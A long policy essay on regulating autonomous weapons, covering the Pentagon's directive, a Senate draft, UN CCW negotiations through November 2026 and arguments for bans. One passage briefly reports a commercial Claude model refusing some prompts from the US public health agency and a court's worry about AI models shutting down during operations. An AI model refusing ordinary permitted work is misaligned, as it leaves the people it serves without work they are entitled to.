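The US government explained in a 2018 white paper that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, types of warfare and functions of the same weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service's primer, human judgment means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and determine that they will use it with care and within the law. It doesn't require manual control. A captain who switches on Phalanx exercises judgment in this sense, and arguably an officer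 who launches a drone to hunt tanks for an hour out of contact does too.

This flexibility is justified, because a ship could not defend itself against a missile that arrives in 20 seconds if a person had to approve every shot. But the wording is so loose that a programme could hardly fail to comply. The directive sets no minimum time for a decision, no maximum number of weapons per operator and no minimum share of wrong selections that operators must catch. It does require training, doctrine that the department reviews periodically, and an interface that trained operators readily understand. All of these help supervisors, but a programme could provide them without measuring how many wrong selections its operators stop.

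The directive is more specific about testing. Testers must establish that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes practicable countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or break off or ask an operator for further input. If its operating state changes, for example through machine learning, testers must check again that it is safe and works as intended.

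These requirements address several of the weaknesses described earlier, such as disguise, use outside tested conditions and careless updates. However, they set no numerical standard for reliability or testing. A weapon must be robust enough to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures", but the directive leaves officials to decide how much evidence of that is enough, although 3,000 successful firings would be much stronger evidence than three.

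#### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, in addition to the ordinary procedures for acquiring weapons. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must agree, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the under secretary for research and engineering in the approval process. A working group that includes the department's lawyers and its operational test office advises these officials. If the officials refuse approval, the programme cannot proceed, but the directive does not require them to publish their decisions or the test results.

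The directive exempts some weapons from the senior review. Defensive systems like Phalanx don't need it if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects, not people. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, are also exempt. The drones used in Ukraine that finish attacks on their own would presumably qualify, because an operator chooses the target. An American version would still have to meet the testing requirements.

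The directive does not seem to cover decision-support software. The text, which CNAS (2023) published with notes by Paul Scharre, applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes mines, unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons. A programme like Maven only recommends targets, so the directive's requirements for realistic testing and senior approval probably do not apply to it, even though the United States reportedly used Maven in almost all of its strikes on Iran.

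The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the testing requirements, when there is an urgent military need. Such needs are most likely to arise in a new war, where conditions may differ most from those in the tests. The defense act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver, and an earlier act requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

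The directive is a department policy, so the executive branch can rewrite it. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days to update it, according to a Chinese-language Xinhua article that summarizes a Washington Post investigation (Tan, 2026, *US and Russia Reported to Have Weakened Safety Clauses in UN Talks on AI Weapons*). The government had not published a new version by late September. The government must notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons. In October the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command (Stanciuc, 2026, *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*), so demand for such weapons is growing while the rules for approving them are unsettled.

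### The Senate committee's text

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill for fiscal 2027 on 10 June 2026. The draft would write parts of the directive into law, including the senior review, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon could then no longer abolish the review just by revising the directive. The text largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it did not intend the rules to discourage autonomous weapons in general.

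The draft partly defines "appropriate levels of human judgment". Systems would have to let operators supervise them, intervene and end an attack. They would also need fail-safe mechanisms for returning to manual control and would have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data. The draft would also forbid using autonomy or AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The effect of a requirement to allow supervision depends on how strictly it is read. On a loose reading, a drone whose radio works until the enemy jams it would comply, because its designers gave the operator a way to intervene, but the most dangerous part of its flight would be unsupervised. A strict reading would require that the operator be able to intervene at every moment until impact. The Pentagon could then hardly use such a drone where jamming is common, unless it trailed an optical fibre or broke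 off its attack when it lost contact.

Systems would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind their target selections. The data are easy to store if the weapon can transmit them or someone recovers the weapon. The logic is harder to record because a learned model has no list of reasons. But if the log includes the image and the model version, investigators can rerun the selection, changing one thing at a time, such as removing the ladder from a van's roof in the image, to see whether the label changes.

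The most useful proposal may be a repository of incidents covering system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If near misses include wrong recommendations that a supervisor rejected, the Pentagon would begin to collect evidence of how often supervision works, which is lacking from past wars.

The repository could also make supervisors seem more effective than they are. Suppose they stop ten wrong attacks and miss ten others, a catch rate of 50%. They know about all ten they stopped, but if investigators confirm only one of the ten they missed, the catch rate calculated from the records will be 10 in 11, or 91%. To correct for this, the Pentagon would need to investigate a random sample of strikes, including those that nobody has complained about.

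None of these provisions binds the Pentagon unless both chambers pass them in the same bill and the president signs it.

#### Who would do the testing

The committee's text would make the operational test office, DOT&E, responsible for ensuring that these systems work as expected in realistic conditions and against adaptive enemies. But the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The office had already lost more than half its staff.

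The cut would not necessarily mean two-thirds fewer operational trials, because the armed services run most of them. The office provides an independent check by approving major programmes' test plans, assessing the results and reporting to Congress as well as to the secretary of defense. As a hypothetical example, if the office had 90 analysts for 180 programmes, each would cover two. If staff shrank in proportion to the budget, the remaining 30 would cover six each. They might still read every test report, but they would have less time to notice, for example, that 3,000 results came from only 30 lorries.

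A supporter of the cut could reply that the services have their own testers, who know the equipment better, and that a second layer of review delays weapons that troops need. That is a reasonable argument against duplicated paperwork, but it is weaker for learned models. A service eager to field a weapon has reason to accept a narrow test, and someone outside the programme is more likely to ask about the conditions the test left out. The cut is only a proposal in a budget request, so Congress could reject it and also give the office new duties.

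### The CCW draft on testing and control

The CCW's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) worked from a draft that its chair revised between sessions. The 18 December version, *Rolling text* (2025), sets out what states should do before and during a weapon's use. It covers many of the right problems but does not specify the standards states should meet.

| Subject | What the December 2025 draft asks of states | What it leaves open |
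|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Review new weapons, and changes that significantly affect targeting | Which changes are significant |
| Testing | Test and evaluate, including with realistic simulations | The number of trials and the acceptable failure rate |
| Bias | Prevent and reduce unintended bias, including in data, as much as possible | Which groups to compare |
| Automation bias | Prevent and reduce it as much as possible | Whether to measure it |
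| Scale | Limit target types, duration, area and number of attacks | The limits themselves |
| Stopping the weapon | Ensure timely deactivation, self-destruction or both | Whether anyone can stop a particular attack |

Most of these clauses begin with "should". Stop Killer Robots wanted the measures on review, testing and bias to become binding, so in its March 2026 statement it asked the group to delete a phrase that describes them as additional to states' legal obligations.

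The draft's general standard is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This resembles the American formula but adds the word "control", which the measures listed under the standard partly define. A responsible chain of command must operate the weapon, and a person must assess the legal obligations. The people responsible must be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, partly by limiting how many attacks it can make on its own. Such a limit is one of the few safeguards that work even when nobody knows the error rate. The weapon must not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during use.

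Other measures are easier to satisfy. The clause on stopping the weapon joins its options with "and/or", so one is enough. A drone that destroys itself after an hour would comply even if nobody could call off an attack it made ten minutes in.

The draft's clause on automation bias applies only to weapons that select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. It could help an operator who monitors such a weapon, or a commander who trusts one too readily when deciding whether to launch it. But automation bias may do more harm when an officer approves a decision-support system's recommendations all day, and the draft does not cover such systems, which include Lavender and Maven.

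Under the draft, each state would judge its own tests, as it does under Article 36, and nobody outside its government would check that it had met the requirements. The draft encourages states to exchange information about their reviews voluntarily, but lets them withhold it for reasons of national security or commercial secrecy. States must also have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may violate the law of war.

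### The dispute over "predictable" and "reliable"

The draft report that the chair circulated in July 2026 has a paragraph on how the weapons operate, which explicitly requires them to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The December draft had no such explicit requirement. In August, the ICRC urged states to keep the paragraph, arguing that it helps put into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. The ICRC also wanted to keep the strengthened testing clause, which now called for tests in realistic and variable operational environments.

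Reliability, predictability, traceability and explainability are different properties. A reliable weapon seldom fails. A predictable one fails only in circumstances its users can foresee, so a weapon with rare but unexplained errors is reliable without being predictable. Traceability means investigators can connect an attack to the people, data and version of the model behind it. Explainability means someone can give the reasons for the model's output.

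Testers can measure reliability, and good record-keeping provides traceability. Predictability is harder to test because it depends on knowing the conditions under which the model fails. Explainability is the most difficult requirement for a learned model. A strict interpretation might require states to exclude most such models from autonomous weapons, but a government could meet a loose one with a chart showing which pixels affected the model's score. A state could therefore have honest technical doubts about the explainability requirement, but it is harder to see a technical objection to requiring that a weapon be adequately reliable.

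The group held the final session of its three-year mandate from 31 August to 4 September and adopted its final report on the last day. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated 3 September. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026), an account of the Post's investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats rewrote much of the text during the final 15 hours and deleted the wording on predictable and reliable operation. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026) adds that the two countries forced the removal of a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI.

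Tan also lists ethical considerations among the deletions, but does not mention traceability or explainability. He describes a closed meeting with the UN cameras off and civil-society observers out of the room. The United States and Russia each had about ten lawyers working on the text, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. The Post relied on three unnamed people and on documents it had seen, so its account of the deletions is better supported than any guess about the motives.

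If the human review requirement meant that a person had to review each target just before a strike, the weapon would no longer be autonomous in the sense used here, so a state that wanted autonomous weapons had an obvious reason to object. A requirement to review the target profile and the area of operation before launch would have left the weapon autonomous.

The American position is also odd because some of the deleted language resembles the Pentagon's own directive. The US government may have been willing to follow such rules at home but not to accept them internationally. Or it may not have wanted to endorse requirements it was about to change in the new directive. Until the Pentagon publishes that directive, the public evidence fits either explanation.

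#### The text that states adopted

The adopted report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. The December draft had called the combination "functionally integrated". The chair told delegates that the new words meant the same thing. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari doubts this because components can operate together without anyone having designed them to form one weapon.

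Suppose a satellite, a drone and an analysis program can all pass data to a missile battery, and the combination used changes from one attack to the next. Any of them might count as part of an autonomous weapon because it can contribute to an attack. States that must review their weapons might then have to review the satellite and the program too. Sari does not say this wide scope is necessarily a flaw, but finds it unclear whether states intended it.

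A wider review could catch errors that pass between systems, which separate tests of each part would miss. But if every sensor on a network counts as part of the weapon, any change to a sensor could raise the question of whether a new review is needed. Lawyers who already have trouble keeping up with one model would then have to follow dozens of components.

Sari nevertheless calls the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough, since it sets out elements of an instrument that every participating state accepted. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch finds that the report does not fully reflect the progress states had made, but considers it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Both assessments are compatible with the Post's story, because a text can be weaker than the previous day's draft and still go further than anything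 all states had agreed on before.

### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW's 128 member states met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the report. According to JURIST, they gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty and put off deciding whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

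CCW members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Russia held up the formal talks by objecting to the agenda on the first day, and it also kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates continued the talks informally. Russia argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons, and that any outcome must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

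The United States favoured voluntary norms. Stanciuc reports that it proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. He also cites two EU diplomats as saying that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with both binding and non-binding parts.

Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the effort for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. The ICRC had asked for binding rules within a year, including prohibitions that go beyond existing law. It said afterwards that it regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

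Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the wording weakened during the last night. The newsletter is openly critical of the outcome, but its description of the decision agrees with the other reports. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft provided for negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", but left its legal force open. Russia reportedly still objected. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the states that wanted a treaty accepted weaker wording because they feared leaving with nothing.

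Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The result commits every member, including Russia and the United States, to work on a text. But the expert group must also draft by consensus, so either country can block a stronger version again.

The dispute over legal form stems from a disagreement about whether existing law already covers the problem. ThePrint reported in March that the United States and Russia, among others, argue that existing rules suffice, while other states see gaps in accountability. Those rules forbid attacks on civilians with any weapon and require feasible steps to verify a target. The argument that existing rules suffice is much weaker for testing. Article 36 requires a legal conclusion about a weapon but does not specify what evidence must support it, so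 two states can test the same model in entirely different ways and both claim to have complied.

A binding protocol that only changed "should" to "must" in the December clauses would legally require a state to test its weapons but still let it choose the number of trials, the conditions and the acceptable error rate. To make compliance checkable, the protocol would have to at least require states to set these before testing and to record the results. States could do both without revealing how the weapon works.

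## When prohibition is the better answer

A treaty that only required testing would let each government field any autonomous weapon that passed that government's own tests. Some campaigners, lawyers and companies want to ban certain weapons or uses. Their proposed bans differ, so an argument for one may not support another.

### What each proposal would forbid

Hardly anyone now asks for a ban on every autonomous weapon. Such a ban would cover Phalanx, Harpy and the tank systems that shoot down incoming rockets, since all of them select and attack targets after a person switches them on. Human Rights Watch called for a prohibition on fully autonomous weapons in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, but it now wants a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others. It repeated its call for a treaty in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), four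 days before the November conference.

The ICRC (2021) also proposes combining prohibition with regulation. It would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to apply force against people. All other autonomous weapons would remain lawful within limits. For example, an army might be allowed to use them only against objects that are military by nature, for a short time, in a place without civilians, and with a supervisor who could step in.

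The ban on targeting people would not cover a weapon that targets tanks, even though it kills their crews. An army could try to exploit this by giving a weapon a target profile for pickup trucks instead of fighters. The ban therefore needs the accompanying regulations, whose limit on types of target would exclude pickups because they are not military by nature.

In its June 2026 briefing, Human Rights Watch joined Stop Killer Robots in calling for a moratorium on AI decision support for targeting. They asked states to immediately stop using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until several conditions were met. Among other things, the systems would have to use reliable, lawfully gathered data, work at a pace their users could follow, and be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

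How much the moratorium would prohibit depends on the word "basis". Suppose a model flags a building, and an analyst then establishes from other sources that it is a command post. On a loose reading, the model was not the basis of the decision, and armies could keep using software that suggests what to investigate. On a strict reading, they would have to switch off much of Maven. The moratorium could also last indefinitely if states interpreted explainability strictly.

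### A supplier's refusal

A company can also forbid its customers to use its product in a weapon. Since March 2025, the American AI company Anthropic has supplied the Pentagon with Claude Gov, versions of its language model for national security work. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

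The company's chief executive explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He objected that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that proper guardrails don't exist. He did not oppose such weapons in principle, and wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense". He had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but said it had not accepted. The refusal did not cover decision support. The war with Iran began two days after the statement, and US forces reportedly used Claude, inside Maven, to suggest targets.

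Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military did not want to use AI to develop weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. If so, the dispute was more about who would decide than about a planned weapon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. When Anthropic held out, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk.

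The courts have disagreed about the designation. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In late November Morse thought the court would probably agree to do so (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

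Lin's order describes the restriction as purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the military used the model. The appeals court's majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. A contract clause can't cause a shutdown, though a model may refuse requests because of its training. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control, the US public health agency. An army that relies on such a model would need to test it for refusals as well as other failures.

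In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative advocacy group, Thayer (2026) objects to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Accountability is also a problem, because voters cannot remove a company's chief executive and the company could change its terms next year. But the company that trained a model may know its weaknesses better than the customer does. A customer's promise to stay within the law doesn't show that the model is reliable enough, because the law sets no error rate. Still, a supplier's refusal is a poor substitute for a ban, because the customer can go to another supplier.

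| Proposal | What it would stop | What it would leave | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total ban | Every weapon that selects and attacks targets itself | Remote control and decision support | Never |
| ICRC plan | Autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people | Other autonomous weapons, within limits | Never |
| Human Rights Watch moratorium | AI as the basis for targeting decisions | AI for other military tasks | When states have met its conditions |
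| Anthropic's refusal | Its own models in fully autonomous weapons | Its models in decision support, and other companies' models | When the models are reliable and guardrails exist |

### Harm that nobody can foresee or undo

The argument for banning unpredictable weapons has three premises.

1. Some weapons can fail in ways that neither testers nor supervisors are likely to catch before people die.
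2. Nobody can undo those deaths.
3. An army should not impose a risk of irreversible harm on people it has no right to attack if it cannot say how large the risk is.

Therefore, states should prohibit these weapons.

Opponents of an express ban argue that the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons already covers the weapons a new one would prohibit. The ICRC agrees that the existing rule prohibits some autonomous weapons, but it wants an express ban to make clear to developers and commanders which weapons are unlawful.

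That reply shows that a ban on uncontrollable weapons would not be radical, but not that it would be unnecessary. Each government still judges its own weapons, so two governments could reach opposite conclusions about the same targeting model. A treaty that banned only "unpredictable" weapons would have the same weakness. When the ICRC published its plan, one expert told Defense One (2021) that the debate would probably turn to what "unpredictable" meant. A ban would add more if it relied on facts that different inspectors would judge the same way, such as whether a weapon can change its target profile after activation.

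Some machine-learning weapons differ from other weapons in that nobody can estimate how often they will kill the wrong people. This is a stronger reason to prohibit them than the irreversibility of the deaths they cause. Deaths from artillery are irreversible too, and so are the deaths that a better weapon would have prevented.

Better testing could therefore rebut the argument for prohibiting a particular weapon. If testers identify the conditions in which it fails, and commanders can avoid them, the argument's first premise no longer applies to that failure. But testing cannot rebut the argument if the weapon keeps learning after launch without firm limits on what it may learn.

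### Supervision that outsiders cannot check

A second case for prohibition starts from what happens to supervisors during a war.

1. Supervisors stop wrongful attacks only if they have enough time and information.
2. In war, commanders are under pressure to reduce the time spent on each target.
3. Outsiders can't tell when this has happened.

A rule that allows a system only if people supervise it will therefore not reliably protect anyone, and states should forbid the system or the use instead.

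The second premise has good support. ARI argues that supervision by a human on the loop breaks down under realistic conditions, and points out that autonomy is most useful where supervision is weakest. The law requires only feasible precautions, so an army that attacks quickly might say that more checking was not feasible. Human Rights Watch replies that an army may not rely on time pressure it created by choosing a fast method.

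The third premise also seems right. An officer who approves a strike after 20 seconds leaves much the same public evidence as one who takes 20 minutes. Even Anthropic, which supplied the model, could not directly see how the Pentagon used it.

A ban on autonomous weapons would also be hard to verify. According to the ICRC, many remote-controlled weapons can already identify, track or select targets by themselves, and a software upgrade or a change of doctrine would let them attack autonomously. It gives the example of sentry guns at borders and military bases, which select human targets but, as far as the ICRC knew in 2021, still needed a person's authorization to fire. An inspector would find the same camera, computer and barrel whether or not the gun required authorization. Even if the inspector checked the software, the army could replace it afterward.

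A ban on a weapon and a requirement for careful human review are both hard to check, but breaking the ban is harder to hide. An army that uses a forbidden weapon widely has to buy or modify it, write instructions and train troops, and any of these steps can leave documents and witnesses. A commander can shorten reviews just by asking for more targets in less time. This requires no new equipment, and careful review may end without anyone deciding to abandon it.

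A treaty could require tamper-evident logs that record what the supervisor saw and for how long. Investigators could examine the logs after a suspicious strike, perhaps years later, so a government would not have to publish its targets during the war. However, a government could defeat the requirement by refusing to let anyone inspect its logs.

Better tests address only part of this argument. An army can plant errors to check whether its reviewers catch them, but outsiders would still have to trust the army's report. The argument is therefore strongest against large-scale uses that depend on careful review, such as selecting people from phone records. It is weak against a ship's gun, which would be reasonably safe even if the supervisor did very little.

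### Who is to blame

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument about responsibility in *Killer Robots* (2007). In outline, it runs as follows.

1. Killing in war is permissible only if it is possible to hold someone justly responsible for the deaths.
2. A sufficiently autonomous weapon makes choices that its programmers and commander neither control nor can predict, so it would be unfair to blame them.
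3. It makes no sense to blame the machine, because nobody can punish it.

Therefore, it is wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child with a rifle acts independently enough that an officer does not control each shot, yet is too young to be fully responsible. Sparrow was writing about future machines with much richer autonomy than a drone that compares camera images with a target profile. A current targeting model is more like an unreliable device, and people can often be blamed for using unreliable devices.

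The main reply is that an officer who launches a weapon knowing that it sometimes picks the wrong vehicle has accepted that risk, just as an artillery officer accepts that some shells land wide. Sparrow finds this reply less convincing the more the weapon decides for itself, because the officer's orders then explain less of what it does.

The doctrine of command responsibility does not quite fit either. It makes superiors liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. A machine cannot commit a crime, so a prosecutor would have to charge the commander with a crime of their own, such as deliberately launching an indiscriminate attack. War crimes usually require intent or knowledge, so probably no one would be guilty of one if testers honestly reported an error rate below 1%, the commander relied on the report in good faith, and the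 weapon killed a family because of a flaw that nobody had imagined.

This gap also arises when people make the decisions. No court convicted anyone over the Vincennes shootdown, but in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability. A state can likewise compensate victims of an autonomous weapon even if no individual deserves punishment.

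A military can also assign responsibility in advance by naming an officer who will answer for everything a weapon does. Navies do something similar when they remove a captain whose ship runs aground, often even if the captain was asleep at the time. The named officer would have a strong reason to demand better tests, and victims would have somebody to question. This would not satisfy Sparrow, who is concerned with whether blame is deserved.

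Testing narrows the responsibility gap by making failures foreseeable. A commander who ignores a report of a known flaw is clearly to blame for the deaths that flaw causes. The argument that nobody can be held responsible therefore gives little reason to ban a weapon whose behaviour is well understood. For failures that nobody could foresee, it supports the same prohibition as the argument about unpredictable harm.

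### Dignity

The remaining argument would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake.

1. If people are to be killed in war, respect for them requires that another person consider whether to kill them.
2. When an autonomous weapon attacks someone who matches its target profile, nobody has considered that person.

Therefore, states should prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, however accurate they are.

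Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made a similar argument in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council. The ICRC also bases its proposed ban partly on ethics. The argument covers enemy soldiers as well as civilians. It does not apply to weapons that shoot at missiles or unoccupied radar sites, so it cannot justify a ban on all autonomous weapons.

Critics reply that people in a war zone would rather survive than be killed by someone who had thought carefully about it. If soldiers would wrongly kill 20 civilians in taking a town and a machine would wrongly kill 5, insisting on soldiers means 15 more civilians die. It would be hard to justify those deaths to the victims' families by saying that the slower method was more respectful. Critics also point out that artillery crews seldom know who is under their shells, and few people think artillery violates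 dignity simply because it is impersonal.

The point about the 15 civilians is strong where the machine is more accurate, though nobody has demonstrated this for a weapon that selects people. It is weaker for an enemy soldier whom either method would lawfully kill, since he gains nothing from the machine's accuracy and may lose the chance that someone decides not to shoot.

In *Goodbye to All That* (1929), his memoir of the First World War, the poet Robert Graves recalls seeing through a telescopic sight a German soldier taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the soldier. Human judgement gave the soldier a chance of mercy that he would not have had against a weapon that fires on a target profile, but it did not save his life.

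The comparison with artillery is harder for defenders of the argument to answer. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon over a small trench line for five minutes has made almost the same judgment that someone makes before a gunner fires at a particular place and time, which is that the enemy is there. The difference defenders can point to is greatest when the weapon searches a wide area for hours and nobody knows whom it will find.

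If the dignity argument against autonomous weapons is sound, it also applies to some uses of decision-support systems. An officer who looks at a name for 20 seconds, only to check that it belongs to a man, has not seriously considered that person.

Testing cannot rebut this argument about dignity, because even a perfect score would not disprove either premise. Nor would a failed test give someone who rejects the first premise a reason to accept it. States that disagree about dignity may still agree to ban weapons that target people, since cameras cannot reliably detect surrender, injury or motive.

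### What a ban would cost

A total ban would do the most harm in defence against fast attacks, where a crew that had to approve every shot might not fire in time. The ICRC's plan would still allow autonomous missile defences because it permits targets that are objects and military by nature, which missiles are. No serious proposal needs to ban these defences, so their usefulness is an argument against a total ban but not against a narrower one.

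Jammed radio links are a harder case. ARI calls them the strongest military reason for autonomy, because a drone that loses contact is useless without it. The midpoints of Bondar's ranges for success rates in Ukraine are 15% without autonomous navigation and 75% with it. At those rates, 100 successful attacks would require about 667 drones without it and about 133 with it.

Most of that benefit would remain under a ban, since drones that only finish attacks on targets an operator chose are not autonomous weapons by the ICRC's definition. A ban would stop drones from searching for new targets after losing contact with their operators. The ICRC's plan would still allow some searches for tanks in areas without civilians, but its requirement for effective supervision would be hard to meet when communications are jammed. States would have to decide whether a short search with a self-destruct timer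 could make up for the lack of supervision.

Accurate weapons might also save lives. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new weapon would kill 30 fewer bystanders a year than the one it replaces if it works as intended, but 400 more if it has a hidden flaw. If *p* is the probability of the flaw, using the weapon for a year saves lives on average only if

30(1 − *p*) > 400*p*,

which means that *p* must be below about 7%. If the true figure is 2%, a ban would cost about 21 lives a year on average. If it is 20%, a ban would save about 56. For a flaw that nobody has imagined, the figure is largely a guess, so neither side can claim that the numbers prove its case.

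The ICRC doubts that autonomy makes attacks more precise, because the user knows less about what the weapon will strike. This doubt is justified for the choice of target but not necessarily for aim. A machine may steer better than a pilot and still hit a vehicle that nobody meant to attack. An army can keep much of the benefit by letting a person choose the target and having the software break off the attack if it detects a child nearby. The army would then use the model only to prevent attacks, and a false alarm would result in a missed target.

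The remaining drawback of a ban is that an army that gave up these weapons could face a rival that stayed outside the treaty and kept them. Russia and the United States resisted a negotiating mandate in November, so a ban might at first bind mainly states that are less involved with these weapons.

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would still allow defences that shoot down drones, which are probably the best answer to a swarm of attack drones. But it would rule out machines that stop enemy infantry from crossing a field, which an army with few soldiers might want. The ICRC lists this use, called area denial, among the claimed advantages of autonomous weapons and compares it to laying a minefield.

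Many governments joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol against chemical and biological warfare on condition that it would not bind them towards an enemy that broke it first. A similar condition would make a ban on autonomous weapons easier to accept, but it would also give governments a reason to keep the forbidden software ready. They could then switch to it within hours, perhaps because of a false report that the enemy had already switched.

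### Blinding lasers and landmines

In 1995 the members of the CCW banned laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. The ban took effect in 1998, and the United States, Russia and China joined it. No army is known to have used such weapons on a large scale since. The ICRC counts this ban and an 1868 declaration against certain exploding bullets among the most effective, because states acted before the weapons were in wide use.

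ARI argues that rules are easier to impose early, because a military programme gains supporters once it is under way and troops come to depend on a weapon once they have it. But an early rule can still be evaded if its wording is too narrow. In 1899 several powers, including Germany, agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gases. In 1915 German troops released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, and Germany's defenders could argue that the agreement did not cover cylinders because they were not projectiles.

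The ban on blinding lasers had advantages that a ban on autonomous weapons may lack. Its drafters could define the weapon by the injury it was designed to cause, so armies kept their laser rangefinders and target designators, even though these can damage eyes by accident. Armies also gave up little, since they could usually shoot any soldier they were close enough to blind, and they all wanted to protect their own soldiers' sight. The treaty has held without inspectors, which weakens the objection that an unverifiable ban is useless, but it doesn't show that a ban could hold when armies badly want the weapon.

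Most states gave up landmines even though armies wanted them. CCW members restricted mines in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996, but could not agree on a ban. A group of governments then negotiated one outside the CCW, where no single state had a veto, and adopted it in 1997. Russia, China and the United States stayed out, but more than 160 states joined and together destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines.

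The landmine treaty covers mines that explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact. It doesn't cover a mine that a soldier watches and sets off by hand. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would make nearly the same distinction, between a weapon that a person fires at someone and a weapon that the victim triggers. In 2021 the ICRC knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people except landmines. For states that remain in the treaty, the ICRC's proposed ban would therefore extend an existing rule from mines triggered by pressure plates to weapons triggered by cameras.

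The ban on landmines has recently lost support. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the landmine treaty, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, which has laid mines widely in Ukraine. Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in the treaty. Ukraine, also a party, told the United Nations in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The treaty does not provide for suspension, and a state that is at war when its withdrawal is due to take effect remains bound until the war ends.

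The great majority of the ban's members remain, so these departures do not show that it failed in general. They do show that it is weakest among states that fear invasion by a larger neighbour. Such a state wants to hold ground with few soldiers, and its neighbour's refusal to join the ban makes restraint look dangerous. Autonomous weapons that target people also allow a state to hold ground with fewer soldiers, so a ban on them would probably come under pressure in the same places.

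A ban on unpredictable weapons has more in common with the laser ban. Commanders have little use for a weapon that may attack their own troops, so they would lose less by giving it up. This ban is therefore likely to be easier to keep than a ban on weapons that target people, but it would be harder to write. Almost anyone can understand a ban on weapons that target people, while states would argue for years about how much unpredictability is too much.

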